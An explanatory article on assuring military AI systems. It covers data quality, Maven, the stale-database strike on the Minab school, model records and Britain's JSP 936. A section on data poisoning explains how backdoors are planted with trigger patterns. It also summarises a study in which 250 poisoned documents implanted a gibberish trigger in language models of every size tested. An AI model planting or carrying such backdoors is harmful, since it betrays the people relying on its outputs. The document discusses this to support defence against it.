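# Assurance of military AI: data, models, computing and human audit

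## What it means to assure a military AI system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find objects in images and other sensor data, to merge many reports into one picture of a battlefield, to suggest courses of action to commanders, and to predict when equipment will break. Assuring such a system means giving good grounds for relying on it in its intended job. A demonstration does not give an officer enough information to decide whether a vehicle detector may be used in war. The officer also needs to know what data engineers built it from, who could have tampered with that data, whether the detector still works in fog, and whether its operators will notice when it is wrong. Most of the public writing on these questions comes from the United States and Britain, and other armed forces may organise the work differently.

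### How a trained model differs from ordinary software

In ordinary software, programmers write the rules. If a supply program must reorder fuel when a depot falls below a tenth of its capacity, a programmer has written that rule, and a tester can check the code against the written requirement. Most current AI consists instead of trained models. Developers collect examples, such as aerial photographs in which people have marked every truck, and run them through a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. An automatic procedure compares the function's answers with the marks and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the function can mark trucks in new photographs. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) puts the number of parameters in computer-vision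 models in the hundreds of millions, and individual parameters generally have no plain meaning.

A tester therefore has no line-by-line specification to check the model against. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), explains that the training data express part of the requirement. For example, a set of pictures shows the model what should count as a truck. If the pictures are wrong or one-sided, so is the requirement. When a model fails a test, there is no faulty line of code to find, and developers may not know what to change. Repeated training on the same inputs can also produce different models, according to the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024).

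Testers also can't solve the problem simply by running more tests. An engineer who has loaded a bridge with 10 tonnes and with 20 can infer what will happen at 15. The Department of Defense's research office points out that testers of machine learning can't make this kind of inference, because small changes in the input often cause chaotic changes in the output and there is no underlying theory for predicting results between test points.

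Accuracy is also less informative than it seems. The manual defines it as the percentage of correct outputs over a specific dataset, so it depends on the dataset as well as the model. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) gives the example of a target recogniser that excels in clear weather and fails in fog. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector is right on 95 per cent of clear images and 60 per cent of foggy ones. It scores 91.5 per cent on a test set with nine clear images for every foggy one. The same detector scores 77.5 per cent in a valley where half the images show fog.

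### Four uses

Browne and Bailey sort military AI by function, and four uses account for most of it. A sensing system might take one frame of drone video and draw a box labeled "truck" around a vehicle. A data fusion system might combine that detection with a radar track and a patrol's written report, showing them as one symbol on a map if their positions and times agree. In decision support, a staff officer selects a target and receives a ranked list of aircraft that could reach it, with flying times and fuel. A predictive maintenance system monitors a force's own equipment and might use vibration and temperature readings from a helicopter gearbox to estimate that a bearing will probably fail within thirty flying hours.

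Errors in these uses have very different consequences. A false alarm about a gearbox grounds a sound helicopter for a day, while wrongly labelling an object as a truck can kill people who had nothing to do with the war if nobody catches the mistake. Browne and Bailey therefore tie the tolerable error rate to the system's role. Whether 5 per cent is acceptable may depend on whether the system controls a weapon or only makes recommendations.

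### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, which US forces used heavily in the 2026 war with Iran, combines sensing, fusion and decision support on one screen. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax, traces it to Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to label drone imagery. According to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, the software company Palantir develops the platform and the government owns it.

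The fullest public description of Maven is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Maven takes in satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the imagery, and a yellow box marks each potential target. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) adds that blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. Analysts review the labels. Within the platform, a user can then pick a target, compare the aircraft or other weapons within reach by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch its effects.

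Several organisations supply the system. Palantir integrates the software. CSIS reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles the government's imagery intelligence, has produced computer-vision models for the programme, and that the language models inside the platform came from the AI company Anthropic. In March 2026 the Pentagon moved oversight of the system to its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO).

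Use of the Maven Smart System has spread quickly. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) lists logistics, readiness and budgeting among the system's newer functions. The head of the CDAO credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day (Harper, 2026).

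These figures measure pace, not how many of the boxes were right. CSIS holds that the system can speed up targeting without loss of rigour, and cites an exercise in which a cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The passage it quotes contains no count of wrong identifications, so it supports the claim about speed much better than the claim about rigour. Palantir says in the Reuters report that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve the targets. That may well be so, but it means that assurance has to cover those people as well as the software.

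### Assurance, testing, evaluation and audit

The most usable set of definitions is in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written by CDAO staff and co-authors from two research organisations. It defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes, within its defined scope and throughout its life, without unacceptable risks. Sufficient confidence is less than certainty, and the definition rules out only unacceptable risks because some risk always remains. Risk combines how bad a mishap would be with how probable it is. An assurance case sets out the grounds for confidence as a claim about the system, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects the two. CDAO has also built a full process around this idea, which belongs with the decision to field.

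Kapusta and colleagues list tests, audits, inspections and simulations together as forms of "assessment" without defining each one. Dstl defines "test" and "evaluation". A test checks a single function against pass or fail criteria, such as whether a detector finds at least nine of ten trucks in a set of images. An evaluation combines many tests with trial use to reach an overall judgement, for instance on whether the detector helps a reconnaissance unit at all. An audit, in the ordinary sense of the word, is an examination by someone independent of the builders, who compares records and actual practice with the builders' claims.

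Each system needs its own "defined scope", called its operating envelope or operational design domain. This is the stated set of conditions (place, weather, sensors, tasks and threats) for which an authority has approved the system. A detector's envelope might be "daylight video from this type of drone, over desert, below 3,000 metres". Evidence gathered within that envelope gives little indication of how well the detector works at night or over forests.

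In contested conditions, an adversary jams signals, transmits false ones, hides, deceives or attacks networks. Dstl includes these conditions in the envelope, counting inputs under deliberate attack as part of the operational domain, along with inputs from a broken camera. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) also includes them and describes operational testing as representative missions against realistic adversaries. This seems the only defensible choice for an armed force, since an envelope without interference leaves out much of what happens in war.

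Dstl says the amount of evidence needed depends on risk and on exposure, meaning how many copies of a system are in use and for how long. By that reasoning, a platform with 100,000 users needs a stronger case than the same software did in a trial with a few dozen. But Dstl also acknowledged in 2021 that nobody had settled how much assurance a given level of risk requires. The Pentagon's manual for operational testing, as issued in December 2024, also leaves a gap by excluding generative AI, which includes Maven's language models, until test procedures for it mature.

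### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's readiness to rely on a system, while trustworthiness is the system's ability to do its job within its operating envelope. One can easily exist without the other. Browne and Bailey note that people have both placed blind faith in military automation and rejected its advice outright, depending on how the system was presented and what feedback it gave. A clearer display can raise trust without making detections more accurate, and people may leave a sound tool unused because an earlier version performed badly.

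Dstl treats trustworthiness as the goal of assurance and asks for evidence against the system as well as for it. A team that has found no negative evidence has probably not looked hard enough. Kapusta and colleagues call a system "assured" once the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the central claim and have accepted the case for it. This definition is more problematic because a hurried committee could accept thin evidence, and the system would count as assured while remaining unfit for use. Avoiding this depends on how good the grounds for confidence are, since approval alone doesn't show that a system is fit for use.

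### From the sensor to the commander

Dstl's short, informal booklet covers requirements, computing hardware, data, algorithms, integration, whole systems and adversaries in turn, because a weakness in any of them can undo good work in the others. A well-designed model can still give wrong answers if somebody has corrupted its training data, or if it runs on a field computer that stores numbers less precisely than the one used to train it.

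The word "chain" fits this kind of dependence, although Dstl does not use it for the whole. Computer engineers use "chain of trust" for a sequence in which each component is checked before anything relies on it. In measured boot, for example, a computer records a fingerprint of each piece of software before running it. For a military AI system, the chain extends beyond the computer to the data, the model and the people. The table follows one imaginary detection, a missile launcher on a desert road, through a system like Maven.

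| Step | What happens | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A drone films a vehicle | The camera works, its position and clock are right, and the vehicle is no decoy |
| Transmission | Video travels to a computer | Nobody has altered, blocked or delayed it |
| Computer | The machine loads and runs the model | It is the approved version, and this hardware gives the same results as the test hardware |
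| Model | A box appears with the label "launcher" | The training data included such vehicles in such light, with correct labels and no planted examples |
| Fusion | Software joins the box to a radar track and an agent's report | All of them concern the same object at the same time |
| Display | The box appears on a map | The user can see how old and how uncertain it is, and the no-strike zones are current |
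| Analyst | A person confirms or rejects the label | The analyst has the time, the imagery and the standing to disagree |
| Recommendation | Software ranks the available aircraft | Fuel and position data are correct, and the ranking follows the commander's priorities |
| Commander | A person decides whether to strike | The commander knows what the system can do and where its evidence runs out |

No single profession can check every row. The transmission and the computer need security engineers, the model needs people who understand its data, and the analyst's row needs someone who has watched analysts work a night shift. The parts of the system also change at different speeds, so a new version of the model may arrive while the analysts' training course still covers the old one. Dstl's rule is that any change to data, algorithm or hardware requires new tests.

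### Where the image of a chain misleads

A chain breaks when one link breaks and holds when every link holds. Neither half of that is reliably true here.

A system can be reliable even if one of its parts is weak, provided other parts compensate. Dstl describes designs in which a simple monitor, written as conventional software, replaces a failed output with a safe default. It also describes designs in which several algorithms do the same job and the system compares their answers. If assessors have strong confidence in the monitor, they need less confidence in the AI component. An alert analyst can similarly compensate for a mediocre detector.

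The opposite case, in which every part passes its own inspection but the whole system fails, is worse. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot whose security testers look for familiar software flaws while a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. Neither group checks whether a doctored sensor input could make the robot move dangerously, so both approve it. Changing one part can also affect how well another works. If engineers adjust a detector to miss fewer launchers, it will usually raise more false alarms. An analyst who had a minute to check each detection may then have only ten seconds, which weakens the human check even though the detector has improved by its own measure.

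A single cause can also make several links fail. Dstl warns about backup systems that share training data. If two detectors each miss one launcher in ten and were built from the same pictures, they will together miss more than one in a hundred. Jamming can degrade a drone's video and its position fix at the same time, and an adversary will look for such shared points of failure.

Finally, these systems often run in a loop rather than a chain. If developers use the analysts' confirmations as labels for the next round of training, a mistake that a tired shift let through is labeled correct, and the next model learns to repeat it.

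## Data quality, provenance and currency

Software processes a wrong entry the same way as a correct one unless someone has built in a check. A system such as Maven uses three kinds of data. Training data are the examples developers use to build a model. Test data are further examples with known answers, which testers keep out of training and use to score the finished model. Live reference data are the records the system looks up while in use, such as lists of military sites and no-strike lists. For example, developers might train a vehicle detector on 50,000 labelled drone images, and testers might test it on 5,000 others. In use, the system containing the detector might then compare each detection with a database of known sites.

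Bad training data produce a poor model, which a good test will often expose. Bad test data can let a poor model pass or make a sound one fail. Bad reference data do not affect the model, so a system can pass every test of its detector and still show a naval base where there is now a school. Testing before fielding gives little protection against this, because the site may change after the test.

### Six measures of quality

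The same six words describe all three bodies of data, but their meaning shifts.

| Measure | Training data | Test data | Live reference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of labels that match what the picture really contains | The same share, to a stricter standard, since each error distorts the score | Share of entries that were right on the date of their evidence |
| Completeness | Every vehicle in every picture carries a mark | No answers are missing, so a correct detection never counts as a false alarm | Every relevant site has an entry, including schools and clinics near bases |
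| Representativeness | Places, weather and sensors resemble the operating envelope | The same, with enough examples of each condition to score it separately | Neglected regions have coverage as good as closely watched ones |
| Label agreement | How far independent labellers give the same answer, beyond chance | The same, with an expert ruling on disputes | How far independent analysts agree on what a site is |
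| Currency | Pictures resemble the vehicles and sensors now in use | Pictures postdate the latest changes in equipment and camouflage | Age of the newest evidence behind each entry |
| Provenance | Who collected, labelled and altered each picture | The same, plus proof that no test picture entered training | Which image or report supports each entry, and who assessed it |

Label agreement is the easiest of these to misread. Suppose two people each look at the same 1,000 small images, each marks 100 of them as missile launchers, and they give the same answer on 900. They agree on 90 per cent of the images, but only 50 images got the launcher label from both. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for agreement expected by chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Two people who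 each marked a random tenth of the images would agree 82 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Even a high kappa doesn't establish accuracy, since two people with the same faulty instructions will make the same mistakes.

Unrepresentative training data is harder to detect from a system's own outputs. Military Times describes an experimental US Air Force targeting model from 2021 that was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, although its confidence scores were 90 per cent. Major General Daniel Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. A model's confidence scores come from the same training as its answers, so they may not show that the training data was unrepresentative.

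### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The fullest account of the causes is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation from September. It relies mainly on anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, so outsiders can't yet check their statements against the inquiry's text.

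The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images had shown the change for years. An Amnesty International analysis cited by Military Times dates the wall between the school and the base to between 2013 and 2016. Commercial images show separate entrances by 2017, and a picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes a picture from 1 December 2025 that shows people in front of the building. The school also had a website and social media accounts.

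At least one American analyst noticed the changes and entered a remark about them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a June Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times. The tool was not linked to the official database from which the US military develops its targets, and the remark never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the same building several more times in later years, but no one updated the database. The report also cites the New York Times' finding that targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery.

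The records still listed the site as an IRGC facility when it was entered into Maven, and it became a recommended target for the first day. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Staff had once needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes.

The target then passed through further reviews, which in American practice have traditionally involved imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express (2026), summarising Bloomberg's reporting, says confidence in the military classification stayed high at every stage. If all the reviewers start from the same database entry and none looks for fresh evidence, they are likely to agree, and their agreement is little better evidence than one reviewer's opinion.

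Two other checks could have drawn on different information. The first, target vetting, is an optional process in American doctrine in which officials examine new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. One former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". US Central Command reviewed its targets beforehand, but according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, it is unclear whether it used target vetting. The second check was a review by specialists in civilian harm, who map the civilian surroundings of a target and propose ways to strike it with less danger to civilians. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team of these specialists from ten people to one, and no team member looked at Minab. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and it is uncertain whether one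 would have led to a warning.

### Responsibility for stale data

Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, according to the officials in the September report, though it is unclear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of what goes into Maven. They added that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from what the contract provides.

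In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) had already reported that former officials blamed the people who gather intelligence and analyse satellite pictures for target lists, rather than the software. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this error, because an internet search could have turned up the school. A week earlier, The New York Times (2026) had reported that investigators had looked at AI models and other software as possible causes, but that officials thought human error more likely.

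These accounts are compatible. People classified the site and failed to correct the entry, but if the September account is right, some staff also relied on a machine for a check that nobody had assigned to it (experiments on over-reliance are covered with the operator's check). The March sources spoke before that reliance was public. "Human error" is therefore a true but incomplete explanation, because what users believe about a system affects how carefully they work. The lack of a check proved at least partly fixable. Shortly after the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies.

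The Pentagon has not published its findings on the Iran school strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to investigate, and one of Bloomberg's sources says the results were submitted in April. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials planned to withhold the report until at least after the elections. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military also delayed a separate intelligence review. President Trump has said he doubts anyone will ever be able to establish what happened.

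In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime and held that the American failure to verify the target went beyond negligence. Human Rights Watch (2026) had earlier called the strike a violation of the laws of war, based on preliminary findings reported in the press.

Sources differ on the death toll. Iranian state media first reported 168 dead, and Military Times attributes a figure of at least 168 to UN and Iranian officials. In April the local prosecutor lowered the count to 156, including 120 pupils. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 people by name, 123 of them children. Bloomberg's June report put the total at nearly 200, while its September report gives more than 150. The Airwars count seems the best supported, since it rests on individual names.

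### How fast a list of sites goes out of date

Nobody has published the number of other wrong entries on the target lists for Iran, but a simple calculation shows how errors accumulate as a list ages. This example assumes, without measured data, that 2 per cent of the correct entries become wrong each year, because a barracks closes or a depot turns into a clinic. The Minab imagery was reportedly seven years old. After seven years without review, 86.8 per cent of the entries (0.98^7) would still be right, and about 130 in a list of 1,000 would be wrong.

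| Assumed yearly rate | Wrong after 1 year, per 1,000 | After 3 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 30 | 68 |
| 2% | 20 | 59 | 132 |
| 5% | 50 | 143 | 302 |

The model treats all sites alike, but buildings in a growing town change use faster than a radar station on a mountain. Most wrong entries would also do less damage than the one at Minab, since hitting an empty warehouse, for example, mainly wastes a missile. Later reviews would remove some of the errors, but if reviewers caught nine in ten of the 132, about 13 would still get through, and reviewers would have to look at new evidence to catch that many.

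Reference data on countries other than Iran have also been out of date. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that in the mid-2010s some targeting data for low-priority places, such as Syria, were 10 or 20 years old. Staff worked double shifts and weekends to update them by hand. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, the intelligence agencies set out to update several thousand outdated targets with new imagery, and updating the critical ones took more than a year. If a force waits for a crisis before reviewing its target list, much of the list will probably still be unreviewed when the war starts.

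### MIDB and MARS

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which studies foreign militaries for the Pentagon, runs the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s. The non-public American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026 and seen by Bloomberg, still treats MIDB as the national database for all target lists and all no-strike lists. A single entry that misclassifies a school can therefore make it a candidate for a target list and keep it off a no-strike list.

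MIDB's weaknesses were public long before the war. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described them in *Defense Intelligence* (2020). MIDB relied heavily on manual updates and could not store everything that forces needed. It also supplied data to hundreds of other intelligence, planning and operational systems. DIA planned no significant upgrade because it was already building a replacement.

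That replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), has been in development since 2018. It is meant to take in far more data, including public information, and to automate much of the updating. Future users also asked to see patterns of activity at a site over time. This might have helped at Minab by showing that the building filled with children on school mornings, a pattern that doesn't fit a naval headquarters.

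The completion date has moved repeatedly. Executive Gov (2023) reported that DIA's director expected full capability in 2025. Defense One (2024) reported a delay of about a year. AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence, quotes a programme official who still considered 2026 achievable and expected to retire MIDB then. By June 2026 both systems were in use, and Bloomberg described the full transition as years behind schedule.

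Questions about data quality would remain even after MARS was finished. Under MIDB's rules, only certain organisations may change records in a given subject area, but DIA wants to let anyone in the defence intelligence community add to or update MARS. GAO found it unclear how the agency would check and validate those records promptly. Open access would have let the analyst of 2019 correct the entry directly, but it also allows more mistakes and gives a hostile insider more opportunities. GAO's only recommendation was that DIA draw up a comprehensive plan for consulting MARS users. DIA issued such a plan in June 2021, and GAO has closed the recommendation as implemented, but this does not show whether the records are accurate.

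MARS also won't connect everything by itself. At least two systems that analysts use to comment on imagery have historically had no link to the authoritative database. The revised doctrine states that "no single interoperable solution has emerged". Some targeting experts want automated comparisons with public sources such as Google Maps, which would flag anomalies for a person to examine. This looks like an inexpensive and useful addition, although public maps can be wrong and an adversary can edit some of them.

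### A sound data pipeline

Most of these failures have known remedies, and the order of the work matters.

Data collection begins with the operating envelope, the range of conditions in which the system must work. For a detector that must work over desert and farmland, by day and at dusk, the team lists the combinations, gathers examples of each, and records the sensor, place, time and height for every picture. It keeps the original files. It also separates training from test data by flight or location. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so splitting them at random would put near-copies of the training pictures into the test and inflate the score.

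At least two people then label each picture without seeing each other's answers. They need a written guide with borderline examples, and they should be allowed to answer "unsure". A more experienced person settles disputes, and the team records the original disagreement, because the model will often struggle with the kinds of pictures that experts disagree about. A second analyst should similarly assess each site entry, using different evidence.

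Each item also needs a provenance record, which lists its source, its date, every later alteration and the people responsible. If a contractor is found to have labelled pictures carelessly for a month, developers can use these records to find the affected pictures, relabel them and retrain the models that used them. Maintenance records need the same care, though their usual faults are better discussed under predictive maintenance.

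Hashing and signing make changes to the data detectable. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one pixel of an image gives a completely different string, and with a modern function nobody can in practice construct another file with the same string. To sign a dataset, the responsible office computes the dataset's hash and combines it with a secret key that only the office holds. Anyone with the matching public key can recompute the hash and check the signature.

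A valid signature proves that somebody with the secret key signed exactly these data and that nobody has altered them since, but not that the data are true. The office may have signed a mistake, the facts may have changed afterwards, or a thief may have used the key. If DIA had signed the Minab entry when it was correct, the signature would still have been valid on the morning of the strike.

Access control limits who can make changes. Proposing a change and approving it should require separate permissions, and a log should record both. The people who build a model should have no access to the test answers. These limits can obstruct corrections, so anyone who spots a mistake needs a way to report it. In a well-designed system, a comment in any connected tool would open a task on the official entry, and a named person would have to accept or reject the comment. There was no such process for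 the 2019 note.

Every reference entry needs a deadline for its next review. It should also show the date of its newest evidence separately from the date of its last review. Otherwise an entry can look current because an analyst glanced at a seven-year-old photograph. Review intervals should depend on the consequences of an error, with the shortest for possible targets near homes and schools. An overdue entry could stay visible on the map but drop out of target lists until somebody has examined new imagery. Commanders may resist this just before a campaign, when the backlog is largest. If they can waive the rule, the waiver should name the person who approved it, and nobody should be able to approve entries in bulk.

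### Data poisoning

The errors described so far were unintentional. In data poisoning, an attacker plants or alters data to make a system built on it misbehave. A crude attack might use wrong labels to make a detector worse at everything. A backdoor is more selective. The attacker adds examples that pair an unusual trigger, such as a painted pattern on a vehicle, with a wrong answer. The model learns this association but works normally when the trigger is absent, so ordinary tests may not reveal the backdoor.

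*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025) tests the former assumption that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make very large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into that text. Each document began with ordinary writing, followed by a short trigger phrase and a run of random words, and was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

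Inserting 100 poisoned documents did not work reliably, but inserting 250 did at every model size. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no meaningful protection, even though the 250 documents made up only about 0.00016 per cent of its training text. The team repeated its runs with different random starting points and, for the two smaller sizes, with half and double the usual amount of clean text, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance.

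The study made models produce gibberish, a behaviour that is easy to plant and to notice. It does not establish that 250 documents could make a model give subtly bad military advice, or that the pattern holds for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data, which is easier with text from the open web than with a closed collection of drone video. The experiment tested language models, so it does not show how many poisoned images it would take to compromise an image detector. The result still undermines the argument that a dataset is safe because it is huge. Developers who buy a model often can't inspect its training data, which is one reason backdoor detection belongs with the checks on models and suppliers.

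The main official advice on protecting such data is *AI Data Security* (May 2025), which the US National Security Agency issued with other American agencies and partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. It covers weaknesses in the data supply chain, malicious changes, and drift, the gradual departure of incoming data from the training data. The agencies recommend provenance tracking, hashes, access controls and signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge. In one of their examples, a public dataset consists only of web links, and an attacker can buy the expired domain of a linked site and replace the pictures. If the dataset's compilers publish a hash for each file, users can detect the switch when they download it.

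This is good advice against tampering, and the agencies also recognise that inaccurate data can do harm even when nobody intends it. But the advice is not binding, and its technical measures work best when the original data were correct. These measures also matter more for reference data than the poisoning experiment might suggest, because an attacker can take a hospital off a no-strike list by changing one entry, whereas corrupting a language model takes a few hundred documents, on the evidence so far.

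## Model records, suppliers and accountability

Provenance records and hashes cover the data, but an investigator who asks why a system recommended a strike also needs to know which model was running, what the analyst saw on the screen, and who approved the system for use. "Accountability" has two meanings here. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct what a model is and what it did on a particular day. Answerability means that a named person has to explain the outcome and bear the consequences. Either can exist without the other. For example, a general can accept full responsibility for a recommendation that nobody can reconstruct.

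### Records of the model

A model card is a short document about one trained model. A card for a vehicle detector might give the intended use (daylight drone video over desert), the share of launchers the model finds in clear and in dusty air, and a warning that the model confuses launchers with fuel tankers. Britain's Defence AI Centre included templates for model cards in its 2026 AI Practitioner's Handbook. In *AI and Defence*, the lawyer Tom Whittaker describes the cards as living documents that give teams an auditable record of a model and make the model easier to reuse.

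A model card covers little beyond the model itself, so the handbook adds system cards, which document the risks and environment of the whole system. The system card for our detector might list the drone's camera, the field computer, the map display and the time an analyst normally gets for each detection.

An AI bill of materials lists the components used to build an AI system. Software companies already keep such lists of the code libraries in their products, so they can tell which products are affected when someone finds a flaw in a library. The AI version adds the datasets, any model the developers started from, the training code and the firms that labelled the data. If researchers discover that someone has poisoned a public collection of aerial photographs, an office with a bill of materials for each of its forty detectors can look up which ones used it, instead of writing to every supplier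 and waiting for replies.

Version control saves each version of the code, data, settings and parameters under its own identifier and records who made each change and when. If a new model does not work properly, engineers can return to an earlier one.

### Reconstructing one recommendation

A decision log records what happened during a particular operation, which none of these records covers. Suppose a system labels a vehicle as a launcher at 04:10 and ranks three aircraft that could reach it. A commander orders a strike, and the vehicle turns out to have been a fuel tanker. To reconstruct the recommendation, an investigator would need at least these fields.

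| Field | Example | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Time and case number | 04:10:22, case 7731 | Which events belong together |
| Model version | Detector 4.2, with the hash of its parameters | Whether the approved model was running |
| Settings | Show detections above 0.70; any standing instructions to a language model | Whether someone changed the behaviour without changing the model |
| Inputs | Hashes and storage addresses of the video, radar track and patrol report | What information the system had |
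| Reference entries | Version of the site record, date of its newest evidence | Whether the system relied on stale data |
| Full output | Launcher 0.74, tanker 0.21; all three aircraft in order | How close the alternatives were |
| Display | The screen as the analyst saw it | Whether the second label was visible |
| Analyst's actions | Name; opened one frame of four; confirmed after nine seconds | How thorough the check was |
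| Approval | Commander's name, authority and stated reason | Who decided, and on what grounds |
| Correction | Later imagery shows a tanker | Whether the error reached the developers |

The software should record these entries automatically, in storage that lets users add entries but not delete them. A reason typed in after an inquiry has started is much weaker evidence than one recorded at the time.

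The log must include the model's output, because running the model again may not reproduce it. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, tested for this variation by having a language model sort 1,200 parliamentary questions by topic and comparing its answers over five repeats with nothing changed. If a supplier hosts the model and has since retired that version, it may be impossible to run it again.

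A headquarters can easily store the entries. At an assumed 50 megabytes per entry, the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in 38 days would take up 650 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Storage is harder on a tablet in a valley where signals are jammed, because the tablet must hold its entries until it can send them.

Even a complete log shows only the circumstances of an output, not why the model produced it. Nobody can tell from the parameters why the model gave the launcher a score of 0.74. A language model can write an explanation on request, but that explanation is another output and may not match the process that produced the first one.

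### The British directive

Much of the public detail on accountability comes from Britain. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, is a directive for staff on defence projects that include AI, except low-risk office tools and similar products. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones.

The directive builds on five ethical principles from a 2022 policy. Human-centricity requires a team to identify everyone the system affects, including civilians and the targets of military action, and to assess the effects on them. Responsibility requires clearly identified people to be accountable throughout the system's life, for example for the correctness of the training data. Understanding depends on the role, so an operator needs to know when a detector fails but not how its training algorithm works.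 Bias and harm mitigation requires a team to look for unwanted bias in data and models. Reliability covers correct operation, sensible responses to inputs the system was not designed for, and security. The directive accepts that it may be impossible to explain an individual decision in human terms, and relies on testing to establish the overall level of risk.

Each use of AI receives an ethical risk rating, from impact and likelihood together, and the rating determines who must approve it.

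| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, a top civil servant, or ministers by exception |
| Major | Defence-wide bodies, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation concerned, such as the Army, which can delegate the decision |

The rating depends on residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if every safeguard is in place and works as intended. This is standard practice in risk management, but it can let an untested safeguard lower the level of approval required. For example, a targeting aid might rate as severe on its own but moderate once a team credits it with a careful human review of each target. Approval would then drop from a top civil servant to the Army. At Minab, several reviews apparently added little fresh evidence, so teams should credit a human check only when someone has measured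 how many errors it catches. The directive partly compensates by giving special attention to AI in weapons effects and to novel or contentious uses. It also requires teams to halt a system whose ethical risks have become unacceptable.

The directive's cover note describes it as in many ways an ideal end state, because many of the supporting tools and frameworks were still in development. It tells teams that can't yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply. The ministry had intended to develop the accompanying guidance, Part 2, during 2024. At least some of it now exists, since *The UK's AI Principles*, a set of cards for discussing military AI ethics, refers readers to a tool in a Part 2 appendix. Whittaker found the handbook's legal and ethical section still unfinished in 2026.

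### The Responsible AI Senior Officers

JSP 936 requires each top-level organisation to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). The organisation's board must also send the Second Permanent Secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that an auditor could check. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the first round of statements. By then 17 organisations had a RAISO, including the Royal Navy and the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters.

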